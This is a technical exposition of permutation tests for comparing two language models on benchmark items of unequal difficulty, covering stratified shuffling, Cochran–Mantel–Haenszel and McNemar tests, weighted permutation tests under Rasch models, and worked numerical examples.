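If $g$ and $g'$ both keep every item in its stratum, so does their composition, since $S_{g(g'(i))} = S_{g'(i)} = S_i$. The inverse of $g$ does too. The allowed permutations therefore form a subgroup of all permutations, and Hoeffding's proof applies. The test is exact whenever shuffling within strata leaves the distribution of the data unchanged under the null.

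Ramdas, Barber and colleagues (2022), in *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions*, confirm that a test using only a subgroup of the permutations gives a valid p-value, whether the analyst lists every permutation in the subgroup or samples from them uniformly and adds 1 to the count. Their theorem assumes that all observations are exchangeable, which items of unequal difficulty are not. Hoeffding's argument works under a weaker assumption because it uses only the permutations in the subgroup. Angelopoulos and colleagues reach the same condition by treating the stratum as a confounder. Permuting within strata is valid if scores are independent of the model label within each stratum.

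If stratum $h$ contains $n_h$ items and A answered $m_h$ of them, the number of distinct labellings is

$$\prod_h \binom{n_h}{m_h}.$$

Each labelling arises from the same number of permutations, so counting labellings gives the same p-value as counting permutations. In the eight-item example, the $4! \times 4! = 576$ permutations produce only 16 distinct labellings, so the one-sided p-value cannot be below $1/16$.

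A stratum that only one model answered contributes a factor of 1 to the number of allowed labellings. If A answered only easy items and B only hard ones, there is only one labelling, so the p-value is always 1 and no restricted test can separate the effect of the model from the effect of the items.

### Right/wrong scores and the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test

With right/wrong scores, the restricted test is the exact form of the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test, a standard medical method for comparing two treatments across several groups of patients. Let $r_h$ be the number of right answers in stratum $h$ from both models together, and let $X_h$ be the number that belong to A. Shuffling the labels in that stratum gives $X_h$ a hypergeometric distribution, the one that describes drawing $m_h$ balls from an urn without replacement:

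$$P(X_h = x) = \frac{\binom{r_h}{x}\binom{n_h - r_h}{m_h - x}}{\binom{n_h}{m_h}}.$$

The shuffles in different strata are independent, so a program can find the distribution of $\sum_h X_h$ by adding one stratum at a time. The better-known large-sample version of the test divides the squared distance of $\sum_h X_h$ from its mean by its variance,

$$\frac{\left(\sum_h X_h - \sum_h m_h r_h/n_h\right)^2}{\sum_h \dfrac{m_h (n_h - m_h)\, r_h (n_h - r_h)}{n_h^2 (n_h - 1)}},$$

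and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom.

The restricted and unrestricted tests can even favour different models. Suppose A solves 64 of 80 easy items and 4 of 20 hard ones, while B solves 19 of 20 easy items and 32 of 80 hard ones. A scores 68 percent overall and B scores 51 percent, so an unrestricted test favours A, with a p-value of 0.015 in the normal approximation. Yet B is more accurate in both strata, with 95 percent against 80 on easy items and 40 percent against 20 on hard ones. If the models were equally accurate within each stratum, A would be expected to solve 73.6 of the items it answered, but it solved only 68. The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test therefore favours B, with a p-value of 0.022.

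The sum $\sum_h X_h$ also determines each stratum's weight. The sum minus its mean equals the total, over all strata, of A's accuracy lead multiplied by $m_h(n_h - m_h)/n_h$, so a stratum in which one model answered only a few items has little influence. An evaluator who wants the benchmark's own weights can instead use them to average the stratum leads. The test remains exact, but the statistic becomes noisier when a heavily weighted stratum has few answers from one model.

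The paired comparison is the special case in which every item is its own stratum. Each stratum then holds two scores, one from each model, and the exact Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test becomes McNemar's exact test. The large-sample formula reduces to $(b-c)^2/(b+c)$ for $b$ wins and $c$ losses.

### When a random draw assigns the items

Whether the labels within a stratum are interchangeable depends on how the items were assigned to the models. Random assignment is the strongest justification for treating them as interchangeable. Suppose the evaluator sorts the items into strata and randomly chooses which items in each stratum A will answer. Under the item-level null, the distribution of the scores does not depend on which model answered which item. The random draw makes every labelling that preserves each model's number of items in each stratum equally likely, so the restricted test is exact.

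This argument does not require the items in a stratum to be equally difficult. In a "hard" stratum, one item may have a 40 percent chance of being solved and another a 1 percent chance. Either item could have gone to either model, and the draw was equally likely to help A or B.

If the evaluator ignored the strata and gave A four of the eight items at random, the unrestricted test would also be exact. A would sometimes receive three easy items, and 17/70 would be the correct probability of so large a lead arising from the assignment alone. The restricted test is exact under that design too, and has the advantage of comparing the models given the items each one received. If the design always gives A three easy items, only the restricted test is valid. Bugni and colleagues exclude the unrestricted test from their study of stratified trials because it is not guaranteed to be valid under such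 designs.

Some random assignment rules make certain labellings more likely than others. A service might balance its load with Efron's biased coin, which with probability $3/4$ sends the next item in a stratum to the model that has had fewer so far, and tosses a fair coin when the two are level. For four items, the order ABAB then has probability $\frac12 \cdot \frac34 \cdot \frac12 \cdot \frac34 = 9/64$, while AABB has probability $\frac12 \cdot \frac14 \cdot \frac34 \cdot \frac34 = 9/128$. An ordinary shuffle gives both orders the same weight, so the proof that the test is exact fails. An exact test would rerun the biased coin to produce each new labelling.

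Random assignment alone does not make the test exact for the average null. Bugni and colleagues study this null for trials that draw people at random from a population and aim to treat the same share of every stratum. If that share is one half and the assignment keeps the groups closely balanced within strata, the restricted test with the usual two-sample t statistic rejects a true null at the nominal rate in large samples. With any other share, it may reject too often. In one of their simulations, with 200 people in four strata and 70 percent treated, the test rejected a true null 10.25 percent of the time at the 5 percent level. The rate was 4.98 percent when the t statistic used a standard error that accounts for the stratification and is recomputed after every shuffle.

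Their simulations also show that an ordinary t test rejects too rarely when it ignores the strata. With half of each stratum treated, the t test rejected a true null in only 0.02 percent of trials in one model, because its standard error included variation between strata that the design had removed. It detected a real difference of 0.5 in 25 percent of trials, while the restricted permutation test detected it in 85 percent.

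These theorems do not cover the eight-item design, in which A answers three quarters of the easy items and one quarter of the hard ones. The exactness result for the item-level null applies to this design, provided the evaluator chose at random which easy and hard items went to A.

### Difficulty that varies inside a stratum

Often nobody assigned the items to the models at random. An evaluator may have only the published results of two models on different subsets of a benchmark, along with a difficulty rating for each item. Shuffling only within bins of similarly rated items then relies on the assumption that the items in each bin are exchangeable, and the p-value becomes less reliable the further that assumption is from true.

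Suppose two identical models, A and B, answer items from one bin. Half the items have a 60 percent chance of being solved and half have a 40 percent chance. A happens to answer 60 percent of the easier items and 40 percent of the harder ones, and B answers the rest. A's expected accuracy is then $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.52$ and B's is 0.48. By the normal approximation, a test that shuffles labels within the bin rejects the true null about 9 percent of the time with 200 items, 24 percent with 1,000 and 81 percent with 5,000. The false rejection rate rises with more items because the false gap stays at four points while the sampling noise shrinks.

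Narrowing the bins shrinks the false gap more than proportionally, because the gap depends on the product of the two imbalances. If halving a bin's width also halves both imbalances, the solving rates become 55 and 45 percent, A answers 55 percent of the easier items, and the false gap falls from four points to one. With 1,000 items, the false rejection rate drops to about 6 percent.

Kim, Neykov and colleagues (2021), in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, prove a general bound of this form. They assume that the items are independent random draws, and that both the share going to A and the distribution of scores change smoothly with difficulty. Let $h$ be the width of the widest bin and $L$ a limit on how fast the two distributions can change. Under their smoother conditions, the probability of rejecting a true null is at most

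$$\alpha + C\sqrt{n}\,L^2 h^2,$$

where $C$ is a constant. For right/wrong scores, these conditions hold if the relevant probabilities change at a limited rate and stay away from 0 and 1. Under the weakest condition they consider, $Lh$ replaces $L^2h^2$.

The proof replaces the binned data with an artificial version in which scores and model labels are independent within each bin. The test is exact for the artificial data, so its type I error rate on the real data can exceed $\alpha$ by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event. Narrow bins keep this distance small, but it grows with $n$.

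Kim and colleagues also show that the rate in the bound cannot be improved in general. If $\sqrt{n}\,h^2$ grows without limit, there are smooth distributions that satisfy the null but for which a restricted permutation test rejects with probability as close to 1 as desired. To keep $\sqrt{n}\,h^2$ constant, a benchmark with 16 times as many items needs bins half as wide. The bound therefore gives a rule for narrowing the bins as a benchmark grows, but an evaluator cannot use it to determine whether five difficulty levels are enough for 1,000 items, because the proof leaves $C$ unspecified.

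Narrow bins also reduce power. A bin contributes nothing to the test if all its answers come from one model. If each item is equally likely to have gone to either model, this happens half the time with two items per bin and one time in eight with four. In the extreme case, every item has a unique difficulty and there is nothing to shuffle. Kim and colleagues prove that other kinds of test have the same problem. If difficulty values almost never repeat and nothing limits how scores depend on difficulty, any test that controls false rejections has almost no power against any real difference.

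To get partly around the trade-off, they propose using narrow bins for the shuffles and wide bins for the statistic. An evaluator might compute how the models differ on easy, medium and hard items, but exchange labels only between items with nearly the same difficulty rating. The narrow bins protect against false rejections. Under certain regularity conditions, the test needs only a constant factor more separation from the null than a test that uses wide bins for both.

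The bins must come from information that does not favour either AI model, such as human ratings. Instead of binning, one can allow all permutations and weight each by its probability given the items' difficulty, but this requires a statistical model of that difficulty.

### Several answers to each item

Language models can answer the same question repeatedly, so an evaluator can make every item its own stratum without losing the power to detect a difference. Suppose each model answers each item $k$ times. If each answer comes from a separate run, the $2k$ answers to an item are exchangeable under the item-level null. The restricted test shuffles the model labels among these answers, in $\binom{2k}{k}$ ways per item. Difficulty does not vary within a stratum, because each stratum contains a single item.

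Rua, Mersha and colleagues (2026) collected data with this structure for *PerfArena*, which ranks 13 language models by the speed, memory use and energy consumption of the programs they write. They drew the same number of independent samples from every model for each combination of problem and programming language. They compared programs only within a combination, so a slow language such as Python cannot count against a model. They measured only correct programs, so models can still have different numbers of measurements, and a shuffle would have to preserve those numbers.

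The alternative is to average each model's $k$ answers and flip the sign of the difference in means. This test is also exact for the item-level null, but it has only two arrangements per item. Suppose two models answer two items four times each. A is right every time, while B is always wrong on the first item and right once on the second. Flipping signs gives four patterns, so the two-sided p-value cannot fall below 0.5. Shuffling the answers gives $70 \times 70 = 4{,}900$ labellings. Ten of these give either model a lead at least as large as the observed one, so the p-value is 0.002.

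The extra labellings require a stronger assumption. If a model wrote its four answers in one session, or a server fault spoiled all four, the answers depend on each other, so labels can only be swapped between whole sets of four. Flipping the means is still valid then if the two models' sets are interchangeable and separate items do not share a fault.

The two methods also treat stable differences between the models in opposite ways. Let $\mu_i$ be the models' expected difference on item $i$ and $\sigma_i^2$ the variance of the difference between their $k$-answer means. Flipping the means gives the item an expected variance of $\sigma_i^2 + \mu_i^2$. Shuffling the answers gives it $2S_i^2/k$, where $S_i^2$ is the sample variance of all $2k$ answers, and the expected value of this is

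$$\sigma_i^2 + \frac{\mu_i^2}{2k-1}.$$

With one answer per model the formulas agree. With five, shuffling includes only a ninth of the squared difference.

As before, the right variance depends on whether the items are a fixed list or a sample from a pool. In the earlier benchmark with 100 easy and 100 hard items, A leads by 30 points on the easy items and B by 30 points on the hard ones. With five independent answers per model on each item, tests at the 5 percent level reject the true average null at the following approximate rates:

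| Method | Fixed list of items | Items drawn at random from a pool |
|---|---|---|
| Flip the item means | 0.4% | 5% |
| Shuffle the answers | 3.7% | 16% |

Flipping the means greatly overstates the variation on a fixed list of items, and shuffling the answers leaves out most of the variation that comes from sampling items. Reducing that sampling variation requires more items, not more answers per item. The p-value of 0.002 in the two-item example is strong evidence that the models differ on those two items, but almost no evidence about a wider pool.

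For the average null on a long fixed list of items, studentizing with each item as its own stratum removes the remaining conservatism, but this requires at least two answers per item from each model.

Equal numbers of answers from the two models matter here as well. Suppose A always gives the same answer to a given item and is right on half the items, while B is right half the time on every item, so the average null is true. If the evaluator collects eight answers per item from A and two from B, the difference in means has a variance of 0.125 per item. Shuffling mixes A's constant answers with B's variable ones and gives an expected variance of only 0.059. With many items, a test of the plain difference in means then rejects about 18 percent of the time at the 5 percent level.

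### Equal averages when a coin decides which model answers

Sudijono and colleagues prove that McNemar's exact test is valid for the average null in coin-toss matched pairs. Similar proofs exist for designs without pairs. These also require right/wrong scores and hold for any number of items. Sudijono and colleagues treat the outcome each model would produce on each item as fixed in advance, so the only randomness is in which model answers. Under the average null, the two models would solve equally many of the listed items.

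The proof is simplest when a fair coin decides, separately for each item, which model answers it. Count one point for A whenever A is right or B is wrong, and take one away whenever A is wrong or B is right. An item's contribution depends on which models would solve it:

| Models that would solve the item | Coin chooses A | Coin chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Both | +1 | −1 |
| Neither | −1 | +1 |
| Only A | +1 | +1 |
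| Only B | −1 | −1 |

Under the average null, only A would solve as many items as only B would, so the contributions of these items cancel. The real total is therefore a sum of fair $\pm1$ steps, one for each item on which the models would agree. The permutation test assumes that the label makes no difference on any item, so it uses a fair step for every item. Its reference distribution is therefore at least as spread out as the real one, so the test cannot reject too often.

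Suppose the models would agree on 12 of 20 items, only A would solve four, and only B would solve the other four. A one-sided test at the 5 percent level rejects when the total is 10 or more. The probability of such a total is 0.021 with 20 fair steps and 0.003 with 12.

Sudijono and colleagues prove the same for a design in which the evaluator randomly picks exactly half of the items for A and gives the rest to B. The permutation test is then Fisher's exact test, the standard test for a two-by-two table of counts. They also show that doubling the one-sided p-value restores the guarantee when the models receive unequal shares of the items. For a two-sided test, the analyst takes the smaller of the two one-sided p-values and multiplies it by four.

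Partial credit can invalidate the test even with equal shares. In their example, adapted to a benchmark, A scores half a point on four of six items and nothing on the other two. B scores a full point on two of those four items and nothing on the rest, so both models total 2 points. If the evaluator gives each model three items at random, then in 2 of the 20 possible divisions A receives both items that B would solve and one of the other two on which A earns half a point. A then scores half a point on each of its three items and B scores nothing. No other labelling of these scores gives A as large a lead, so the one-sided p-value is $1/20$. A test at the 5 percent level therefore rejects the true null 10 percent of the time.

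Two practical designs meet the coin-toss premise. An evaluator can divide a task set at random between the models, or a service can send each user's request to one of them by a fair coin toss. The usual benchmark run does not meet the premise, because both models answer every item. Its uncertainty comes from the models' random sampling or from the choice of items, and the theorem covers neither. Without either source, counting right answers would show whether the average null is true, and no test would be needed.

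### Average differences across general strata

The theorems for the average null cover random assignment across one undivided list and within pairs, but not within strata of 20 or 50 items. *Exact and Conservative Inference for the Average Treatment Effect in Stratified Experiments* (Li, Spertus and Stark, 2025) gives a method for strata of any size and any number of items assigned to each model. It also requires right/wrong scores and random assignment within strata. For two models, it works as follows.

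1. Sort the items in each stratum into four hypothetical types, depending on whether both models, only A, only B or neither would solve them. The evaluator does not know how many items are of each type, so list every combination of counts that could have produced the observed results.
2. Keep the combinations that satisfy the average null, which are those with as many "only A" items as "only B" items over the whole benchmark.
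3. For each remaining combination, redraw the assignment within strata many times and calculate how often the estimated overall gap is at least as large as the observed one.
4. Report the largest of the resulting p-values.

If the average null is true, the true combination is on the list, so the largest p-value is no smaller than the valid p-value for that combination. Li and colleagues repeat the calculation for other values of the average difference to get a confidence interval.

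The method is slow because the number of combinations multiplies with each added stratum. In simulations, it took up to half an hour with three strata and 60 subjects in total, and did not finish in that time with four or five strata. A faster variant computes a p-value within each stratum for every possible difference there, then combines the p-values across strata. It handled five strata in about 15 seconds but usually gave wider intervals.

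They compare these methods with the usual normal-approximation interval, which requires very little computation. They ran 100 simulated trials per setting. In most settings, the nominal 95 percent interval contained the true average difference in about 95 percent of trials. In one setting, with strata of 10 and 40 subjects and large effects in opposite directions, it did so in only 56 percent.

The methods can also agree closely. Li and colleagues reanalysed a trial of the drug vedolizumab in 102 patients, divided by whether they were taking antibiotics. Their most precise method gave an interval of 6 to 38 percentage points for the increase in the remission rate, the same as the normal approximation. The trial's original Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel interval was 5 to 38 points.

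## Proofs: generalized permutation tests

When two models answered different items, an analyst can compare them by shuffling labels within difficulty strata, but a stratum that only one model answered then contributes nothing. A *generalized permutation test* can use such strata too, by moving scores between easy and hard items and weighting each rearrangement by how probable it would be if the models were equally good.

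Statisticians also use the name "generalized permutation test" for a test that draws permutations from an unusual set or distribution but still assumes exchangeable data, so it does not protect against unequal difficulty. A paired comparison needs neither kind of generalized test, because every sign pattern has the same weight under the item-level null.

### Any set of permutations, if the data are exchangeable

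The usual proof requires the allowed permutations to form a group. Ramdas and colleagues remove that requirement. Let $q$ be any probability distribution over permutations, including one that gives most of them probability zero. The analyst draws one reference permutation $\sigma_0$ from $q$ and computes

$$P = \sum_{\sigma} q(\sigma)\, \mathbf{1}\{T(X_{\sigma \circ \sigma_0^{-1}}) \ge T(X)\},$$

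where $X_\sigma$ is the data reordered by $\sigma$, $\sigma_0^{-1}$ is the permutation that undoes $\sigma_0$, and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. If the data are exchangeable under the null, $P$ is at most $\alpha$ with probability at most $\alpha$.

An example with four observations shows why the test needs $\sigma_0$. Let $X_1, \dots, X_4$ be independent draws from a normal distribution, and let $T = X_1 + X_2$. The analyst uses three permutations: the identity, one that swaps $X_1$ with $X_3$ and $X_2$ with $X_4$, and one that swaps $X_1$ with $X_4$ and $X_2$ with $X_3$. The last two both change the statistic to $X_3 + X_4$. Without $\sigma_0$, the p-value is $1/3$ whenever $X_1 + X_2$ is the larger sum, which happens half the time. A test at level $1/3$ therefore rejects a true null with probability $1/2$.

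With $\sigma_0$, the p-value stays at $1/3$ only if the analyst draws the identity permutation. If $\sigma_0$ is one of the swaps, the three composed permutations are that swap, the identity, and both swaps together. Applying both swaps exchanges $X_1$ with $X_2$ and $X_3$ with $X_4$, which leaves $T$ unchanged, so the p-value is $2/3$. A p-value of $1/3$ now has probability $1/6$, well within the limit.

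For fixed data, each permutation $\sigma'$ has its own p-value, the total weight under $q$ of the permutations whose statistic is at least $T(X_{\sigma'})$. Among the permutations with p-values of at most $\alpha$, take the one with the smallest statistic. Its p-value is at least the total weight of this group, because every permutation in the group has a statistic at least as large. The group's total weight is therefore at most $\alpha$, so a random draw $\sigma_0$ from $q$ belongs to it with probability at most $\alpha$. Because the data are exchangeable, this bound still holds when the real dataset replaces the one reordered by $\sigma_0$.

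This argument uses exchangeability only for the permutations that $q$ can produce, so it also works for sign flips under the item-level null. To flip exactly half of the items, an analyst can draw one pattern that does so as the reference and multiply each of the other patterns by it, sign by sign. The p-value is then valid even though the patterns that flip exactly half of the items do not form a group.

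Ramdas and colleagues also warn against pairing each random permutation with its reverse to reduce simulation noise. The analogous mistake in a two-sided sign-flip test is to pair each sign pattern with its opposite. The two patterns give the same absolute sum, so $M$ patterns contain only $M/2$ independent comparisons. The smallest possible p-value, $1/(M+1)$, then occurs with probability $1/(M/2+1)$, almost twice as often as it should.

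Because $\sigma_0$ is random, two analysts with the same data can report different p-values, such as $1/3$ and $2/3$ in the four-observation example. Averaging the p-value over all choices of $\sigma_0$ removes this randomness, but the average can be $\alpha$ or less with probability up to $2\alpha$, so the analyst should double it. In the example, the average is $5/9$ when $X_1 + X_2$ is the larger sum, and doubling it gives $10/9$, which is capped at 1.

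These methods do not correct for data that are not exchangeable, because the formula for $P$ does not account for how probable each rearranged dataset is. In the earlier example, two identical models got a p-value below one in a million because A answered mostly easy items and B mostly hard ones. Adding $\sigma_0$ to that test would change nothing, since the set of all permutations is already a group.

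### Which permutations keep the test's power

Ramdas and colleagues left open how powerful these tests are. Kim and Kim (2026), in *When Do Generalized Permutation Tests Achieve Optimal Power?*, answer the question for unpaired comparisons of two means. They measure how unevenly $q$ spreads the labels in two ways. One compares how often each observation lands in the treated group, and the other compares how often each pair of observations lands there together.

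If the noise has the same distribution for every observation and both measures shrink to zero as the sample grows, the test detects small differences as often as the standard z-test. If the noise is normal and either measure does not shrink to zero, the test's rejection threshold does not converge to the z-test's for at least one significance level.

In their simulations, the z-test would detect the chosen difference 44 percent of the time. Ordinary shuffling came close, and so did shuffling within two large blocks, although the blocks allow only a tiny fraction of all permutations. Shifting all the labels along the list by a random number of places detected the difference about 28 percent of the time. A fixed list of 20 random permutations detected it about 30 percent of the time, and permutations that mostly kept neighbouring observations together detected it 8 percent of the time. All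 five permutation tests rejected true nulls at most 5 percent of the time, so a poor choice of $q$ only reduced power.

They also compare full shuffling with shuffling inside two strata whose means differ. If the means are one noise standard deviation above and below zero, the power in large samples is 20 percent for full shuffling and 44 percent within strata. At two standard deviations, the power of full shuffling falls to 1.5 percent, while the power within strata stays at 44 percent. The within-stratum permutations form a subgroup, so $\sigma_0$ has no effect on the within-stratum test.

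Under their null hypothesis, all observations have the same distribution, and the strata differ only under the alternative. Benchmark strata, however, differ in difficulty whether or not the models differ in performance. If each model answers half of every stratum and the stratum means are one standard deviation above and below zero, the same large-sample formula implies that full shuffling at the 5 percent level rejects a true null about 1 percent of the time. If the shares are unequal, full shuffling can reject a true null far more than 5 percent of the time. Kim and Kim leave open how to choose $q$ from estimated strata without losing exactness.

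### Weights for data that are not exchangeable

Roach and Valdar (2018), in *Permutation Tests of Non-Exchangeable Null Models*, start from a null hypothesis under which some orderings of the data are more probable than others. Let $g_0(x)$ be the probability density of the data under the null, or simply the probability if the scores are right or wrong. Averaging it over all $n!$ orderings gives

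$$h(x) = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi} g_0(\pi x).$$

Write $\phi(x)$ for the probability that a test rejects when it sees data $x$. Roach and Valdar call $\phi$ a generalized permutation test at level $\alpha$ if

$$\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi} \frac{g_0(\pi x)}{h(x)}\,\phi(\pi x) = \alpha$$

for essentially every $x$. The ratio $g_0(\pi x)/(n!\,h(x))$ is the probability of the arrangement $\pi x$, given that the data consist of these scores in some order. If all the orderings are equally probable, every ratio is $1/n!$ and the definition reduces to that of the ordinary permutation test.

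The proof of exactness has three steps.

1. Sort all possible datasets into families, where each family contains every ordering of one collection of scores.
2. Within a family, multiply each dataset's null probability by its rejection probability. By the definition, these products add up to $\alpha$ times the family's total probability.
3. Add the results for all families. The family probabilities sum to 1, so the test rejects a true null with probability $\alpha$.

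Unlike Hoeffding's proof, this one requires no exchangeability, because the weights account for the differences between arrangements. It does require the right $g_0$. If the analyst uses $\tilde g$ and the true density is $g$, Roach and Valdar show that

$$\left|\int g\,\phi - \alpha\right| \le \int |g - \tilde g|.$$

The right-hand side is the $L^1$ distance between the two densities, which is twice the total variation distance.

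Roach and Valdar call it unrealistic to assume that an analyst fully knows the densities under both the null and the alternative. They add that an analyst who did could more directly use the Neyman–Pearson likelihood ratio test, which is the most powerful test between two fully specified hypotheses. A permutation test doesn't require the full null density, because any factor that all rearrangements share cancels out of the weights.

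### Weighted exchangeability and the conditional permutation test

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give a name to data that such weights can handle. Observations are *weighted exchangeable* if their joint density has the form

$$f(v_1,\dots,v_n) = \prod_{i=1}^n w_i(v_i)\; g(v_1,\dots,v_n),$$

where $g$ does not depend on the order of its arguments. All the differences between positions are then in the functions $w_i$. Independent observations with different distributions qualify if no observation can take values that are impossible for the first. Independent answers to items of unequal difficulty therefore qualify under the item-level null, as long as no item is certain to be solved or failed.

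Tibshirani and colleagues applied the idea to *conformal prediction*, a method for building prediction intervals that works like a permutation test in reverse. They predicted the noise of aircraft wings from 1,503 measurements and made the test cases differ systematically from the training cases. Unweighted intervals meant to contain the true value 90 percent of the time did so only 82 percent of the time. Correct weights raised this to 91 percent, and weights estimated from the data worked equally well. However, the example had only five input variables, and the estimation method suited the way they had created the difference. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) notes that the guarantee requires weights that are exactly or nearly correct.

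Berrett, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders*, apply weights to a problem closer to model comparison. They test whether two variables are independent once a third is known. For benchmarks, the variables are the score $X_i$, the label of the AI model that answered, and the difficulty $Z_i$ of the item. If $q(x \mid z)$ is the probability of score $x$ at difficulty $z$, the test draws each permutation $\pi$ with probability proportional to

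$$\prod_{i=1}^n q(X_{\pi(i)} \mid Z_i).$$

The analyst then computes the usual p-value, including the added 1. The weights are Roach and Valdar's, with difficulty as the source of non-exchangeability. Berrett and colleagues prove that the p-value is valid for any statistic if $q$ is correct.

### Equal ability on items of known difficulty

Item response models, which educational testers use to score exams, supply a candidate for $q$. The simplest, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, gives each test taker an ability $\theta$ and each item a difficulty $b_i$. The probability of a right answer is

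$$P(x_i = 1) = \frac{e^{\theta - b_i}}{1 + e^{\theta - b_i}}.$$

Under the null hypothesis, A and B have the same ability $\theta$. If all the answers are independent, the probability of a complete list of answers $x$ is

$$g_0(x) = e^{\theta \sum_i x_i}\; e^{-\sum_i b_i x_i} \prod_{i=1}^n \frac{1}{1 + e^{\theta - b_i}}.$$

Moving right answers from one item to another does not change how many there are, so the factor $e^{\theta \sum x_i}$ is the same for every rearrangement. The final product does not involve the answers. Both cancel, and the weight of an arrangement is proportional to

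$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i b_i x_i\Big).$$

The analyst therefore needs the difficulties but not the common ability. Berrett and colleagues prove more generally that any factor that depends only on the score or only on the item cancels.

With two items, the calculation fits on one line. Equally good models solve the first item with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.3. A answers the first and gets it right, and B answers the second and gets it wrong. The observed arrangement has probability $0.9 \times 0.7 = 0.63$, and the alternative, in which A is wrong and B is right, has probability $0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.03$. The one-sided p-value for a lead by A is

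$$\frac{0.63}{0.63 + 0.03} = 0.95.$$

An unweighted test treats the arrangements as equally probable and gives 0.5. The odds stay at 21 to 1 if both models are weaker. With success rates of 1/2 and 1/22, for example, the two probabilities are $21/44$ and $1/44$.

The numerator must include the observed arrangement. Roach and Valdar define the "significance" of their most powerful test as the total weight of arrangements that favour the alternative *more* strongly than the data do, which here would be 0. This total is the level above which their randomized test has some chance of rejecting, but it is not a valid p-value.

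In the opposite outcome, where A fails the easy item and B solves the hard one, the one-sided p-value for a lead by B is $1/22$, or 0.045. Two answers are enough for significance at the 5 percent level because the assumed difficulties make this outcome so unlikely for equally good models.

In the earlier eight-item example, where A answered mostly easy items and B mostly hard ones, the unrestricted test gave a p-value of 0.24 and the test within strata gave 1. If the success rates are 0.9 on easy items and 0.3 on hard ones, the weighted p-value is 0.73. The observed arrangement has 54 percent of the total weight of the 70 arrangements.

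The weighted test is most useful when the models share no stratum. Suppose A answers four easy items and solves two, while B answers four hard items and solves three. With the same success rates, the weighted test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.011 in favour of B, whereas a test that permutes only within strata would always give 1. But this result depends entirely on the difficulty scale. If the odds of solving an easy item are only three times the odds of solving a hard one, instead of 21 times, the p-value rises to 0.19.

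In the Rasch model, two AI models with equal ability have the same chance of answering each item correctly, so a rejection does not necessarily mean that one has a higher average score.

### Computing the weighted p-value

When answers are scored right or wrong and the item difficulties are known, a program can compute the p-value without random permutations. An item of difficulty $b_i$ has weight $e^{-b_i}$, and a set of right answers has the product of its items' weights. Adding one item at a time, the program computes the total weight of all sets of $a$ right answers on A's items, for each $a$, and does the same for B. If the models have $t$ right answers together, the weight of a split into $a$ for A and $t-a$ for B is the product of A's total for $a$ and B's total for $t-a$. The p-value is the weight of the splits at least as favourable to A as the observed one, divided by the weight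 of all splits of $t$.

Graded scores usually require sampling. Berrett and colleagues divide the observations into random pairs and swap the values in each pair with odds that depend on the weights. In the Rasch model, if item $i$ is right and item $j$ is wrong, the odds of swapping are $e^{b_i - b_j}$ to 1, so right answers tend to move to easier items. Repeating this many times gives one rearranged dataset.

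Berrett and colleagues first run the swaps from the real data to a hidden intermediate dataset, then generate every copy from there with the same number of rounds. Under the null, this makes the real data and the copies exchangeable, however few rounds the analyst uses. A single long chain of swaps would not be exact, because successive datasets in the chain resemble each other more than they resemble the real one. Berrett and colleagues used 50 rounds in their experiments; too few leave the copies similar to the real data and reduce power.

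Drawing permutations uniformly and weighting them afterwards can also give a valid p-value, if the calculation includes the observed arrangement. Tenzer, Mandel and Zuk (2019), in *Testing Independence under Biased Sampling*, warn that this can perform very poorly, because nearly all the draws may have negligible weight. In the eight-item example, a uniform draw has only a 1 in 70 chance of picking the arrangement that has 54 percent of the weight. On a benchmark with hundreds of items of very unequal difficulty, uniform draws might never include an arrangement of comparable weight.

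### Items that differ in discrimination

Common ability cancels only because ability affects every item in the same way. Many item response models add a *discrimination* $a_i$, which measures how sharply the chance of success on an item rises with ability:

$$P(x_i = 1) = \frac{e^{a_i(\theta - b_i)}}{1 + e^{a_i(\theta - b_i)}}.$$

The weight of an arrangement is then proportional to

$$\exp\Big(\theta \sum_i a_i x_i - \sum_i a_i b_i x_i\Big).$$

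Moving a right answer to an item with a different discrimination changes $\sum a_i x_i$, so $\theta$ no longer cancels. Suppose two items have difficulty 0 and discriminations 2 and 1, and model A solves the first while model B fails the second. This arrangement is $e^{\theta}$ times as probable as the alternative, in which A fails and B succeeds. With the same data and item parameters, the p-value for a lead by A is therefore 0.12 if both models have ability $-2$, 0.5 if they have ability 0 and 0.88 if they have ability 2.

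An analyst can restore exactness by allowing only rearrangements that leave $\sum a_i x_i$ unchanged, for instance by exchanging answers only between items of equal discrimination. This uses the same subgroup argument as for difficulty strata. If every item has a different discrimination, there may be no answers left to exchange. Alternatively, the analyst can compute a p-value for every possible ability and report the largest, which is a valid p-value but may be close to 1.

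In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) fitted an item response model with both difficulty and discrimination to the results of 102 language models, separately for each of six benchmarks. They found that many items with low discrimination had wrong answer keys. A Rasch model would treat a mislabelled item like any other, although better language models are hardly more likely to be marked correct on it.

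### When the difficulties are estimates

The true difficulty of a benchmark item is unknown, and estimating it from other models' answers makes the test approximate. Berrett and colleagues prove that if the estimates do not depend on the scores under test, estimated weights raise the false rejection rate by at most the total variation distance between the true and assumed distributions of all $n$ scores.

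The total variation distance covers all the scores jointly, so small errors accumulate. In this example, two equally good models each answer half the items. The true success rates are 55 percent on A's items and 45 percent on B's, but the analyst's difficulties imply 54 and 46 percent. They explain only eight points of the expected ten-point gap, and the other two look like a lead for A. The middle column is the nominal 5 percent plus a standard upper limit on the distance, about $0.01\sqrt{n}$ here. The last column is the actual rejection rate, calculated with the normal approximation.

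| Items in total | Highest false rejection rate the bound allows | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | 5.5% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 52% |

With 10,000 items, the bound is useless because even a test that always rejects satisfies it. The actual rejection rate is also too high at that size, as it was with wide difficulty bins on large benchmarks.

The bound depends only on the size of the errors. If each success rate were off by one point in a random direction, the bound would be the same, but the errors would mostly cancel in the gap between the models and the test would reject about 5 percent of the time. Berrett and colleagues note that their bound covers the worst possible statistic and that simple statistics may be much less sensitive to such errors.

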